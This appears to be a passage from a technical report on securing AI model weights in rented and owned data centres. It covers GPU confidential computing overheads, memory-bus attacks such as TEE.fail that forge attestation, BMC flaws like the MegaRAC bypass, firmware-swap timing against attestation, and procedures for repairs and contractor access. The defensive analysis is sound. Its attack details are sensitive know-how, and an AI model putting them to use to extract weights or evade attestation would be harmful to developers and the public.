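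Outsiders have trouble checking these claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered documents and experiments. Only one component, the GPU's kernel driver, was open source, and the researchers could only make reasoned guesses about some of the others. They found weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. A later version of the study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. By contrast, anyone can read Caliptra's circuits. A developer that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting its cloud provider has to place much of that trust in Nvidia and the processor's maker instead.

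### How much slower is it?

The most detailed recent measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200s and Intel processors. They work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of protection, so they have a reason to want low overheads, though they also published unfavourable results.

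| Work | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Generating text on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Generating text on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11% to 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

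The gap between tuned and standard software has little to do with encrypting large amounts of data. Much of it comes from giving the GPU its instructions. Each time the processor submits a job to the GPU, the protection adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with a small model, the software submitted about 185 jobs for every step of text generation, which adds

$$185 \times 12\ \mu s \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

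to a step that takes about 4.5 milliseconds without protection. The protected step therefore takes roughly half as long again. If the software bundles the jobs and submits them all at once, it pays the 12 microseconds once. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The other large loss comes from the way standard software fetches each finished word from the GPU. The protection forces the GPU to wait for this transfer, and a patch moves the transfer into the background.

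The tuned figures also depend on the length of the answer. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens, because most of the encrypted traffic between GPUs occurs while the model reads the question. Nvidia reports a similar best case, with protected inference (running a finished model) reaching up to 98% of normal performance. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

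Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results throughout the run, and Blackwell encrypts every exchange. The arithmetic itself hardly slows down. A slowdown of 11% to 13% would stretch a 100-day training run to 111 to 113 days. That's expensive on a large cluster, but a developer with a model worth stealing might well accept the expense.

An earlier study made training look hopeless. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. In the setup they studied, each GPU keeps a full copy of the model, and the GPUs pass their results around a ring to combine them. With n GPUs and k such exchanges in each training step, the number of encryption and decryption operations is

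$$4 \times k \times (n-1)$$

ResNet-50, a small image model, needs 5 exchanges per step, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations, and ran 41.6 times slower. Sending fewer, larger bundles reduced the slowdown to about 3 times.

Lee and colleagues emulated the protection by running their own encryption programs on the GPUs, because Nvidia hadn't yet released a driver that supported it on several GPUs. The Blackwell measurements used Nvidia's actual link encryption, so they are a much better guide to the overhead a developer would face today. But the formula is still useful for seeing how overhead could become a problem at larger scale, since the amount of encryption grows with the number of GPUs in the ring.

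### Training across many servers

All these measurements used at most eight GPUs in one server, while a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. Nobody appears to have publicly shown a large multi-server training run under these protections.

Nvidia's confidential mode is likely to slow data transfers between GPUs on different machines. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads data directly from the GPU's memory using GPUDirect RDMA, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its host processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. On their server, the encrypted path between a GPU and the processor carried about 10 gigabytes per second, and adding processor threads didn't make it faster.

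Suppose each GPU has to send 20 gigabytes to other servers in every training step. A fast network card, at 50 gigabytes per second, would need 0.4 seconds. The encrypted path would need 2 seconds just to get the data out of the GPU. If the rest of the step takes 5 seconds and doesn't overlap with the transfer, the step grows from 5.4 seconds to at least 7, an increase of about 30% or more. Real software hides some of the delay by calculating while it sends, so the slowdown could be smaller, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure it.

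A newer standard called TDISP should help by letting a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU and a network card as part of its protected area, so the two devices could exchange data directly again. The processor, the GPU and the network card must all support TDISP, and the hardware and drivers for this weren't yet available for the server used in the 2026 tests.

Larger groups of GPUs would also reduce the problem. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia advertises "near-unencrypted performance" across the rack, but it has published no measurements to support this. A large training run would still need many of these racks.

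Confidential mode also makes debugging slower, which the benchmarks don't measure. Engineers normally use Nvidia's profiling tools to find why a run is slow, and confidential mode disables most of them. With thousands of GPUs and daily failures, this could annoy a training team more than the 12% performance loss.

### Three attacks on the memory connection

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks using small devices they had built to fit onto the connection between a server's processor and its memory modules. The attacks extracted secrets even though Intel's and AMD's protections encrypt the memory's contents.

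| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Access to data protected by Intel's SGX, and a way around AMD's attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | An attestation key from Intel's SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, and DDR4 is an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the first two attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. The TEE.fail attack matters more for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory current servers use. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and its Xeon 6 as affected, and the B200 server in the performance tests above had a Xeon 6. The Hacker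 News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and requires physical access to the server and control of the operating system's kernel. Both would be hard for a burglar to get, but a dishonest operator already has them. Secure enclaves are meant to keep the operator out. Vendors offer them for machines that an attacker fully controls, according to the summary of *TEE.fail* on Georgia Tech's website.

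Someone with the processor's attestation key can sign a false report that a virtual machine is confidential. The researchers showed that they could then run AI work without any protection while Nvidia's attestation still passed, and they didn't have to break the GPU itself. In the procedure above, the developer's key server would accept both reports in step 5 and send the data key to a machine that the operator can read.

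A list of known processors doesn't help here, because the operator can take the key from a processor that is on the list. Such a list was a good defence against keys stolen from someone else's machine, as in the earlier attack on AMD's EPYC.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Nvidia's position is less clear. Its white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but it also lists as a goal that devices on the PCIe and memory connections should not be able to leak data. The exclusion is hard to apply to TEE.fail, because hobbyists can buy the equipment second-hand.

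The locks and cameras in data centres, which the vendors point to, may be reasonable protection against one bribed employee. These attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and a technician who tried one on a live server would have to explain why the server went down and what was attached to its memory. But the operator controls the locks and cameras, so a customer cannot reasonably rely on them if its worry is the operator itself or a government that can give the operator orders.

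### Taking the host processor out of it

Thiergart and colleagues object in the SL5 draft that Blackwell's memory isolation, like its code verification, depends on the host processor's TEE. TEE.fail shows why this dependence matters, since an attack on Intel's processor was enough to defeat protections that Nvidia sells.

The draft proposes making the accelerator a security domain of its own. The accelerator should decide which parts of its memory the host may read, and even an administrator with full control of the host shouldn't be able to overrule it. It should keep its keys in a separate secure element that the host can't access, and encrypt its links to other accelerators. Since the data has to be unencrypted while the chip calculates, the draft also proposes tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory, which might erase the data when it detects an intrusion.

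*Ascend-CC*, a research design from Huawei and ETH Zurich, shows that an operator can be partly kept out of the machines it runs. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) trust the accelerator but treat the entire host as hostile. They built a prototype on Huawei's Ascend 910A by changing its firmware and drivers, without new hardware.

The owners of the model and the data each agree on a key with the accelerator and send it their encrypted files through the host. When the host instructs the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator removes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the model and data. It then encrypts the result before letting the host read it. The SL5 draft calls for the same order. Someone who recorded the host's memory would get encrypted files whose keys the host never had, so a device like the one in TEE.fail should be of little use against this design.

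The host still chooses which operations the accelerator performs. A simple job might copy two tables of numbers in, multiply them and copy the result out. Each operation is legitimate and carries a valid signature, but a hostile host could add another copy operation that puts some of the model's weights in the output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

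To stop the host from running an altered sequence of operations on the model, Ascend-CC has the model's owner compute a code over the approved sequence. With the toy hash from earlier, operations numbered 12, 45 and 77 give 124577, which hashes to 29. If the host inserts a second copy operation (number 12), the input becomes 12451277, which hashes to 66. The codes don't match, so the accelerator does not decrypt the weights. The real code depends on a secret key, so the host can't compute a valid code for its altered sequence.

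The protection slowed inference by 0.91% and 0.028% in the two cases that Dhar and colleagues highlight, which were language models with 125 million and 8 billion parameters. Both models are small by current standards. A single 910A chip, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, couldn't run a 13-billion-parameter model on inputs of more than about 2,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that training would work in the same way, but they report results only for inference. They exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from timing or power use, and their argument for the design's security is informal.

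An AI developer can't install something similar on its Nvidia GPUs without Nvidia's help, because the GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Thiergart and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't need the vendor. The developer could combine many small operations into a few large ones, verify that none of these leaks data, alone or in combination, and permit no other operations. This would mean more work for the developer's engineers. The draft does not settle whether either approach is practical for training, or whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for its 2028 to 2029 target.

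### Removing the login

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, limits what its own staff can do. Its Nitro system moves storage, networking and management from the host's main processor to separate cards. The hypervisor that remains is small and has no remote login. AWS says that no employee can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory there. Administrators send a limited set of commands, which the system checks and logs, and none of them returns customer data. AWS's larger Nvidia GPU servers also use Nitro.

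NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design on AWS's behalf and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims. This is better evidence than AWS's word alone, but the review covered the architecture at one point in time, and AWS has continued to write and update the software since. A customer has to trust that the hosts it rents still match the design NCC Group examined. Confidential computing is meant to address this problem by having every machine provide a signed report.

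Nitro also requires no extra encryption between processor and GPU, and it works for ordinary training across many servers. It may be the more practical protection for a developer mainly worried about a curious or bribed administrator. It offers less protection if AWS's management orders a change to the software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has no interactive debugging and no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to type commands on a distant server. Staff can see only the logs and measurements that Apple's engineers defined in advance. Apple publishes the software images for outside researchers to examine and enters their hashes in a public log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers running listed software can read it. If Apple installed a version that copied requests, it would have to publish that version, or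 users' devices would not send requests to the servers running it.

Like Nitro, Apple's system has no operator login, and it adds public evidence of what each server runs. But it only serves finished models. Its servers delete a user's data after answering, which suits a request that lasts a few seconds. A training run has to keep its weights for months, save them repeatedly and let engineers find out why the model has stopped improving. A developer could build a training cluster with a similar public log and no shell, but its engineers would need much better predefined measurements than most teams have now.

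### Owning the machines instead

A developer that owns its servers and their building doesn't have to keep an outside operator out. It chooses the guards and administrators, and it can forbid anyone to open a server alone.

An owner can also set physical limits that a tenant can't. Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that caps how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days, even for a thief who had broken every other protection. In a rented data centre, the operator controls the cables, so the customer cannot tell whether the cap is still in place.

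| Arrangement | Who could still read the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rented server | The operator's administrators and anyone with physical access |
| Rented server with Nvidia's confidential mode | Someone who attacks the hardware physically, or a dishonest chip maker |
| AWS Nitro | Someone who changes AWS's software, or attacks the hardware physically |
| Server and building owned by the developer | The developer's own administrators and the repairers it lets in |

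Owning the data centre changes who the insiders are but doesn't remove them. The developer still needs administrators with the same powers that a cloud provider's staff had. A young company may be worse at vetting and monitoring them than Amazon or Microsoft, which have done this for years. The developer also gains no control over the chip designer or the foundry. A developer that doesn't already own data centres would need years and billions of dollars to build one for frontier training.

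Some developers could own the servers and rent only the floor space, power and cooling. The landlord then has no logins, but its staff can still get near the machines. Confidential computing works better against people with logins than against people who can handle the hardware, as the TEE.fail attack requires. A locked cage with the developer's own cameras and guards would remove much of the risk from the landlord's staff. Confidential mode would still be worth its 11% to 13% overhead for training on a single server, as a check on the developer's own administrators.

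No publicly proven version of that combination is available yet for a training run across thousands of GPUs. A developer that fears a bribed cloud administrator can reasonably rent from a provider with a design like Nitro. If it fears that a state might compel or infiltrate the provider, it needs to control the building, because every commercial protection described here can fail once an attacker has enough time alone with the server.

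## What changes when machines are updated, repaired and monitored all the time?

A games console and a training server can both have a root of trust, locked debug ports and a secret stored in fuses. The console leaves the factory sealed and is meant to stay that way, whereas the server gets new firmware within weeks, and a technician may open its case before its first training run ends. Continuous administration lets the operator do things that a console maker can't, but it also means that many of the checks described so far go out of date soon after they pass.

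### A console and a server compared

| Question | Games console | Training server |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The buyer, who may be the attacker | An operator with guards, cameras and network logs |
| How often does its code change? | When the owner connects it and accepts an update | Somewhere in the cluster, almost every day |
| Who may open it? | The maker's repair shop | The operator's technicians and several suppliers' contractors |
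| How fast can someone fix a flaw? | As soon as the owner updates, but never if the flaw is in ROM | Within days or weeks, if the operator acts |
| Can someone revoke a stolen key? | Only on consoles that go online | Yes, on every server the operator runs |

A flaw in the ROM of a server's chip is as permanent as one in a game console. But the operator knows where all its affected servers are and can move them to less sensitive work. If a device identity key is stolen, the operator can also delete that one entry from its list of accepted machines.

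A console is easier to protect against someone opening the case than a training server is. Payment terminals go further, with a switch that erases the terminal's keys when someone opens it. In a training server, the same switch would erase its keys at every legitimate repair, and the operator would have to enrol the server again each time. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for AI servers among the things engineers still have to design.

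### Dozens of interruptions a day

The best-known figures come from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for example for firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have

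$$\frac{419}{54} \times \frac{100{,}000}{16{,}384} \approx 47 \text{ a day}$$

Newer data from Meta give both a lower and a higher figure. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. It also reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers of eight would have only about 29 interruptions a day. Because the two figures differ so much, a range of 29 to 80 is safer than any single number.

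Training software can't absorb most of these faults. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of serious errors on Nvidia's A100 and H100. More than 99% of errors in one small processor on the GPU, which takes over work from the driver, put the GPU into an error state and made jobs fail. In ordinary training, all GPUs work in step, so one failure forces the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting takes up to 10 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that only the affected group has to restart.

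The number of failures that need a technician is less clear. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days. But automation only restarts the training job, usually without the broken server, and somebody still has to repair that server later. Many faults, though, need no repair. In the newer data, a restart usually cleared faults in the core of the operating system.

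*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 250 to 625 failures a month, or about 8 to 21 a day. Over a 100-day run, technicians might open 7% to 17% of the servers. The real share could be lower because some servers fail repeatedly. Meta, for example, traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong or impossible numerical results to seven servers.

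### Secure boot was weeks ago

Secure boot checks a server's code at start-up, and a healthy server can then run for weeks. When a training job restarts after a failure elsewhere, the healthy servers usually restart only the training software, without repeating the firmware checks. If an intruder later exploits a bug to change a program in memory, secure boot won't detect the change.

Repeated attestation detects only changes that leave a new measurement, such as a restart with different firmware. The registers contain hashes from when the code was loaded, so the healthy machine in the toy example would keep reporting 38 even after an intruder had taken over one of its running programs.

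That is still useful against a temporary swap. Suppose a dishonest administrator restarts a server with an old, vulnerable version of its firmware, uses the flaw to copy some weights, and then restores the current version. If the verifier asks only at midnight, the administrator has almost a full day for this. If it asks at random times, on average once every $T$ hours, the chance of at least one request during a swap that lasts $d$ hours is

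$$1 - e^{-d/T}$$

If each server receives one request an hour on average, a three-hour swap has a 95% chance of coinciding with at least one, but a 20-minute swap has only a 28% chance. With one request a day on average, the chance for the three-hour swap falls to 12%. Hourly requests are manageable, since 12,500 servers would produce only three or four answers a second. The operator also has to treat a missing answer as a failure. Otherwise, the administrator could avoid detection by disconnecting the server from the verifier during the swap.

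A restart counter can reveal firmware swaps made between two requests. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that counts its own restarts and includes the count in its signed answers. Installing the old firmware and then restoring the current version takes two restarts. If the count was 41 at noon and 43 at one o'clock, the server restarted twice in between, even though the hashes were correct at both times.

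With dozens of failures a day, an attacker could make the swap during a real outage, when two extra restarts would surprise nobody. The operator therefore needs to match every change in the counter with an entry in the repair or update log, and investigate any change that has no matching entry.

Restarting servers regularly is the simplest remedy against an intruder who changes only programs in memory. Salpekar and colleagues keep some GPUs on standby to replace failed ones quickly. An operator could use a similar reserve to swap 20 healthy servers for 20 freshly restarted ones whenever the job stops anyway. At 47 stops a day, this would restart 940 servers a day and cover all 12,500 in about 13 days, though it might make each stop a little longer. A restart won't remove malicious code that the intruder has stored in flash if the signature check on that flash is flawed, as Supermicro's was.

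### Each update changes the expected hashes

Training servers use new kinds of hardware, so they need frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates (*TrainMover*, 2024). During the Llama 3 run, automated maintenance of this kind interrupted training at least once a day.

A genuine update changes the measurements just as an attack does. In the toy start-up, the second file was 4518 and the final register value was 38. An attacker's one-digit change made the final value 41. If the vendor fixes a bug and the file becomes 4520, the final value is 44. A verifier whose reference list contains only 38 would reject both machines, so the operator has to add 44 to the list before updating the first server. After updating the last server, the operator should remove 38. Otherwise, someone could reinstall the old version and still pass verification wherever the version counter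 allows that version.

Most updates take days to reach the whole cluster, and until then both versions are legitimate. A server with ten components, each running either its old or its new firmware, could have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, legitimate combinations. If all ten firmware hashes went into one register, a verifier that checked only the final value would need 1,024 reference values. A verifier that replays the log and checks each hash separately needs only 20, two per component.

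Anyone who can edit the reference list can make malicious firmware look approved, so the people who install updates shouldn't also control the list.

Updates can also cause failures. In Meta's newer data, a serious firmware bug caused a growing number of failures in SSDs (storage drives built from flash chips) by leaving them unable to accept new data. An operator can limit such damage by updating in stages. It might install a new version on 125 of its 12,500 servers, watch them for a week, then update another 1,250 and finally the rest. If the new firmware ruins drives, the operator loses 1% of its servers instead of all.

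Staging gives less protection against a malicious update with a genuine signature, because the attacker can make the code do nothing for the first month. Staging also leaves most of the servers vulnerable for longer. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the time between publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has shrunk sharply since 2018. When attackers are already using a flaw, an operator may only have time to test the update for a few hours on the first 125 servers.

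### The management controller

Administrators use a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) to fix it remotely when it hangs. The BMC has its own processor, memory and flash chip. It starts when the server gets power, before the main processor does, and keeps running when the rest of the server is off. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), one login can let an administrator see the server's screen, use its keyboard and power switch, start it from a virtual disk, and install new firmware. The BMC can also change start-up settings, and it reports temperatures, fan speeds and power use.

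An attacker who controls the BMC can't forge a vendor's signature, so if the main processor checks its own start-up firmware, it will still reject a version altered through the BMC. But the attacker could set the server to start from another disk or, on some servers, turn off the check on the operating system. Measured boot should record such changes, so the server would fail attestation if someone checks it.

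Because a BMC login is so powerful, operators are supposed to connect BMCs to a separate management network. Some servers have a dedicated port for this, with its own cable and its own access rules. In others, the BMC shares a port with the server's ordinary network card. The access rules for that port were probably written for the server, and they may leave the BMC open to many more people. Moore notes that the board's designer chooses between a dedicated and a shared port years before anyone plans the data centre's network.

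Even a dedicated port doesn't isolate the BMC completely, because the BMC is also connected to the main processor inside the case. An attacker who controls the operating system may therefore be able to reach the BMC without using the management network. This is a particular problem for clouds that rent out whole physical servers, since the customer controls the operating system. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that a customer could leave malicious BMC firmware on such a server, where it would affect later customers.

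Attackers can also get in through management software. Cloud operators use OpenStack Ironic to prepare and assign physical servers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw that let a user with permission to set up a server send commands directly to its baseboard management controller (BMC). Putting BMCs on a separate network doesn't stop this attack, because Ironic has legitimate access to that network and passes the commands on.

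### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

American Megatrends (AMI) makes MegaRAC, BMC firmware that many server makers use. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085. An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface could gain full control without a password by making a request look as if it came from the server itself. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker with that control could install malware beneath the operating system, alter firmware, damage hardware with excessive voltage, or keep restarting servers until someone intervened by hand. The restarts alone would be enough for a saboteur who wants to delay a training run. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks and its language is dramatic, but these powers follow from what a BMC is built to do.

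AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of MegaRAC, the firmware it supplies to server makers. The makers have to build the fix into their own versions and test it before operators can install it. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* names Nvidia, AMD and Supermicro among the companies that use MegaRAC. Only some makers had released patches when the article was published.

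On 25 June 2025, 106 days after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. Federal agencies had three weeks to act, until 16 July, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Eclypsium's researchers speculated about state-sponsored groups, according to TechSpot, but that isn't evidence of who carried out the attacks.

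That July, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that probably ran MegaRAC. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, couldn't tell which of them had the fixed version. The larger counts from 2026 include other makes of BMC, so they don't show whether the number of vulnerable MegaRAC servers has risen or fallen, but they do show that many operators still leave BMCs open to the internet. Moore found 83,659 exposed BMCs after excluding probable decoys, which made up 22% of all the devices that answered his scan. Scans that don't filter out decoys may therefore give inflated figures.

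Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports another scan, which found 36,872 BMCs. Of these, 24,650 gave any caller a code computed from the account's password, which an attacker can use to test guesses without further contact with the BMC. The weakness, public since 2013, is part of an old management protocol called IPMI, so no patch removes it. Nvidia's security researchers confirmed it in their own tests of BMC firmware. The researchers behind the scan tested two BMCs at an American company that rents out GPU servers, and recovered both factory passwords. They reported this the same day, and the company closed the access.

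Servers that can't be reached from the internet often have weak passwords too. Moore found 694 working BMCs made by HPE that still had their factory passwords, only six of which were on the public internet. An intruder who gets onto the management network of an operator that keeps factory passwords could take over one server after another. Moore therefore recommends turning IPMI off where possible, giving each BMC its own username and password, and putting each on its own small network segment so that one compromised BMC can't reach the rest.

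Recovering from such an attack is hard because even a firmware update may not remove malicious code from the BMC's flash chip. The iLOBleed malware, found in HPE BMCs in 2021, faked updates and stayed in place. The operator may have to read or rewrite the flash chip directly, or use a separate root of trust to check what the BMC loads.

### What to check after a repair

A repair can undo several protections at once. The technician may need a debug unlock, the replacement part has its own history and firmware, and photographs of the old board are out of date. In Meta's newer data, faults in the GPU's memory were the most common cause of interruptions, at 22.9%. Because this memory is in the same package as the GPU, a permanent fault usually means enrolling a new accelerator.

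The first security decision is which part to replace. *HardwareDx* (2026) presents a system that uses a server's internal layout to make this choice. If two GPUs are no longer detected and both depend on the same chain of PCIe connections, the system attributes the fault to that chain. If they are on different chains, it usually attributes the fault to the GPUs. If the diagnosis is wrong, a technician replaces a good part with one the operator knows less about. An attacker who can falsify the fault reports, perhaps through the BMC, could choose which part gets replaced.

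Early warning makes repairs safer as well as quicker. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system called Falcon, which tries to predict GPU failures before anyone files a repair request. With some notice, the operator can move the work elsewhere and clear the server before the technician arrives. A sudden crash may leave a copy of the GPU's memory on disk.

The operator could then handle each repair like a small new delivery:

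1. Withdraw the server's access to the training network and to its disk keys before anyone opens the case.
2. Unplug the server, so that the BMC turns off and the memory loses its contents.
3. Record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and check the new one against purchase records.
4. Photograph the board and compare it with pictures from before the repair.
5. Install approved firmware on the new part, including its own controllers.
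6. Run attestation on every component that supports it, and confirm that the debug ports are locked.
7. Run a test calculation with a known result.
8. Issue new keys and let the server rejoin the job.

For the test calculation, the operator could use a method that Salpekar and colleagues developed to find silent data corruption. The operator would train on the same data on different servers, with settings that make every operation repeatable, and compare the saved results. Results from healthy servers of the same type should match exactly, without the rounding differences that arise between different types of accelerator. The method can expose a faulty replacement or a crude Trojan, but not a Trojan that acts only during the real training run.

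If each check took an hour of staff time, 21 repairs a day would need about three people working full shifts. That's a small expense for a cluster worth billions of dollars. It's harder to ensure that whoever is on duty is willing to keep a server out of the job over one mismatched serial number when hundreds of engineers may be waiting for it.

### Retired parts

A part that leaves the data centre for good needs different treatment, because the operator can't check it again. Storage drives are the most dangerous, since they may hold saved copies of the model. A BMC's flash chip can also contain passwords and details of the management network, and network cards may store settings or keys.

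A careful operator erases a drive before letting it go, but a broken drive may not accept the erase command. Some SSDs in Meta's cluster, for example, stopped accepting new data, so nobody could overwrite them, though someone might still be able to read them. Operators can prevent this problem by encrypting each drive from its first day and keeping the key elsewhere. Destroying the key then makes the data unreadable, even if the drive no longer works. An operator that isn't sure the encryption was on should shred the drive, even though the maker may refuse a warranty replacement without the old drive.

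The American bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. Some were later sold through an online auction site with customers' data still on them, and in 2022 the bank agreed to pay a $35 million penalty. Some of its other retired devices had an encryption feature that the bank had left off for years. An AI developer that lost a drive in the same way might never find out, because the buyer would have no reason to report it.

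On the day a retired server leaves, the operator should cancel its identity, its accounts on the management network and its keys on the key server, as with a chip sent back for repair. If the operator waits until the disposal firm confirms destruction, someone at that firm could use the identity for several days.

### Would it be safer to seal the servers?

Administration helps most after someone finds a flaw. An operator that followed the news could take its MegaRAC servers off any exposed network in March 2025, watch for signs of attack, and patch the servers when its supplier released the fix. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that the team caused deliberately. It looks for faults, not spying, but similar monitoring could also help show that a server is doing something unexpected,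 and console makers have nothing comparable for consoles in people's homes.

The route an administrator uses to patch 12,500 servers overnight could also deliver malicious firmware or commands to all of them. By contrast, an attacker who modifies game consoles with a soldering iron has to open them one at a time. The operator can never close the update route completely, because an urgent patch may be needed at any time. Monitoring has a similar drawback, since the software often needs extensive rights on every server.

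An operator could lock every server case at the start of a 100-day training run, leave failed servers where they are and replace them with spares. At IBM's failure rates, a cluster of 12,500 servers would need roughly 830 to 2,080 spares. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost between $250 million and $625 million. Much of that money wouldn't be lost, because the operator could repair the failed servers after the run and use them again. But few companies would leave that many accelerators idle while they are short of computing power.

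Microsoft has shown that sealed servers can work. In 2018 it sank a steel tank with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, where no technician could reach them for two years. It reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. They weren't training servers, so the result may not carry over to densely packed accelerators. Sealing the cases during a training run could still be worthwhile for a cluster that holds a developer's most valuable model, because it would keep repairers away from the hardware while the weights are in memory. It wouldn't prevent remote access, which administrators on shore had even to the servers on the seabed.

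## How is the access of administrators and support contractors limited?

Amazon and Apple have removed the operator's login from some of their servers, but most clusters still depend on people who can log in to fix problems. An operator can limit how long that access lasts, what it covers and who else must approve it.

### One repair, from ticket to expiry

Suppose a GPU in one server starts reporting memory errors. The monitoring software moves the training job to a spare server and opens a ticket, a numbered record of the fault. A contractor from the server's manufacturer asks for access to repair the faulty server.

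A contractor has no rights on any machine until a ticket is opened for it. If 40 contractors could log in to all 12,500 servers at any hour, they would have 12 million server-hours of possible access every day. Limiting each contractor to the server on an open ticket reduces this to 42 server-hours, assuming 21 two-hour repairs a day. Someone who steals a contractor's password when no ticket is open can't use it to log in to any server. Contractors also can't browse, since they need a recorded fault on a particular machine. This works only if the monitoring software opens the tickets, because contractors who can write their own can invent a fault.

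Next, a second person has to approve the request. The approver works for the operator and checks that the fault is real, that the job has left the server and that the contractor is asking for server 3,108 only. This prevents one dishonest person from acting alone, but two can still cooperate. Suppose each of 100 administrators has an independent 1% chance of having taken a bribe. There is a 63% chance that at least one has, and a 26% chance that at least two have. If requesters can choose their approver, two corrupt administrators can get a request approved. If the system picks the approver at random, a corrupt administrator with one accomplice has a 1 in 99 chance of being assigned that accomplice, and every refusal leaves a record. The NIST rules on which Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft suggest rotating the approver's duty to reduce the risk of such collusion.

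The support contractor gets a menu of commands instead of a shell. The menu might let them read the error counters, run a memory test, restart the GPU or install firmware from an approved list. None of these commands copies memory or opens a network connection, so a contractor with a good reason to be on the server still can't search it for weights or leave a program behind. But a "send diagnostic file" command that accepts any file name could also be used to send out a saved copy of the model.

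Every command goes into a log on a separate machine, run by a team with no rights on the servers. The log doesn't prevent any command from running, but it stops an abuser from hiding what they did. It can use the same extend rule as measured boot. With the toy hash, commands numbered 31, 45 and 12 take the register from 00 to 31, then 41, then 38. If someone later deletes command 45, recomputing the register gives 8, and an auditor who kept the original 38 will notice.

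The contractor's access expires at 6:30, whether or not the work is finished. Without expiry, old access rights accumulate, and a contractor's password stolen in October might still open a server the contractor repaired in March. The system also has to close open sessions, or a contractor could keep access by staying logged in.

If the memory test fails, a technician has to replace the GPU. A menu of commands can't restrict what the technician physically does to the machine, so the operator has to rely on an escort and on the checks after the repair.

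### Emergency access

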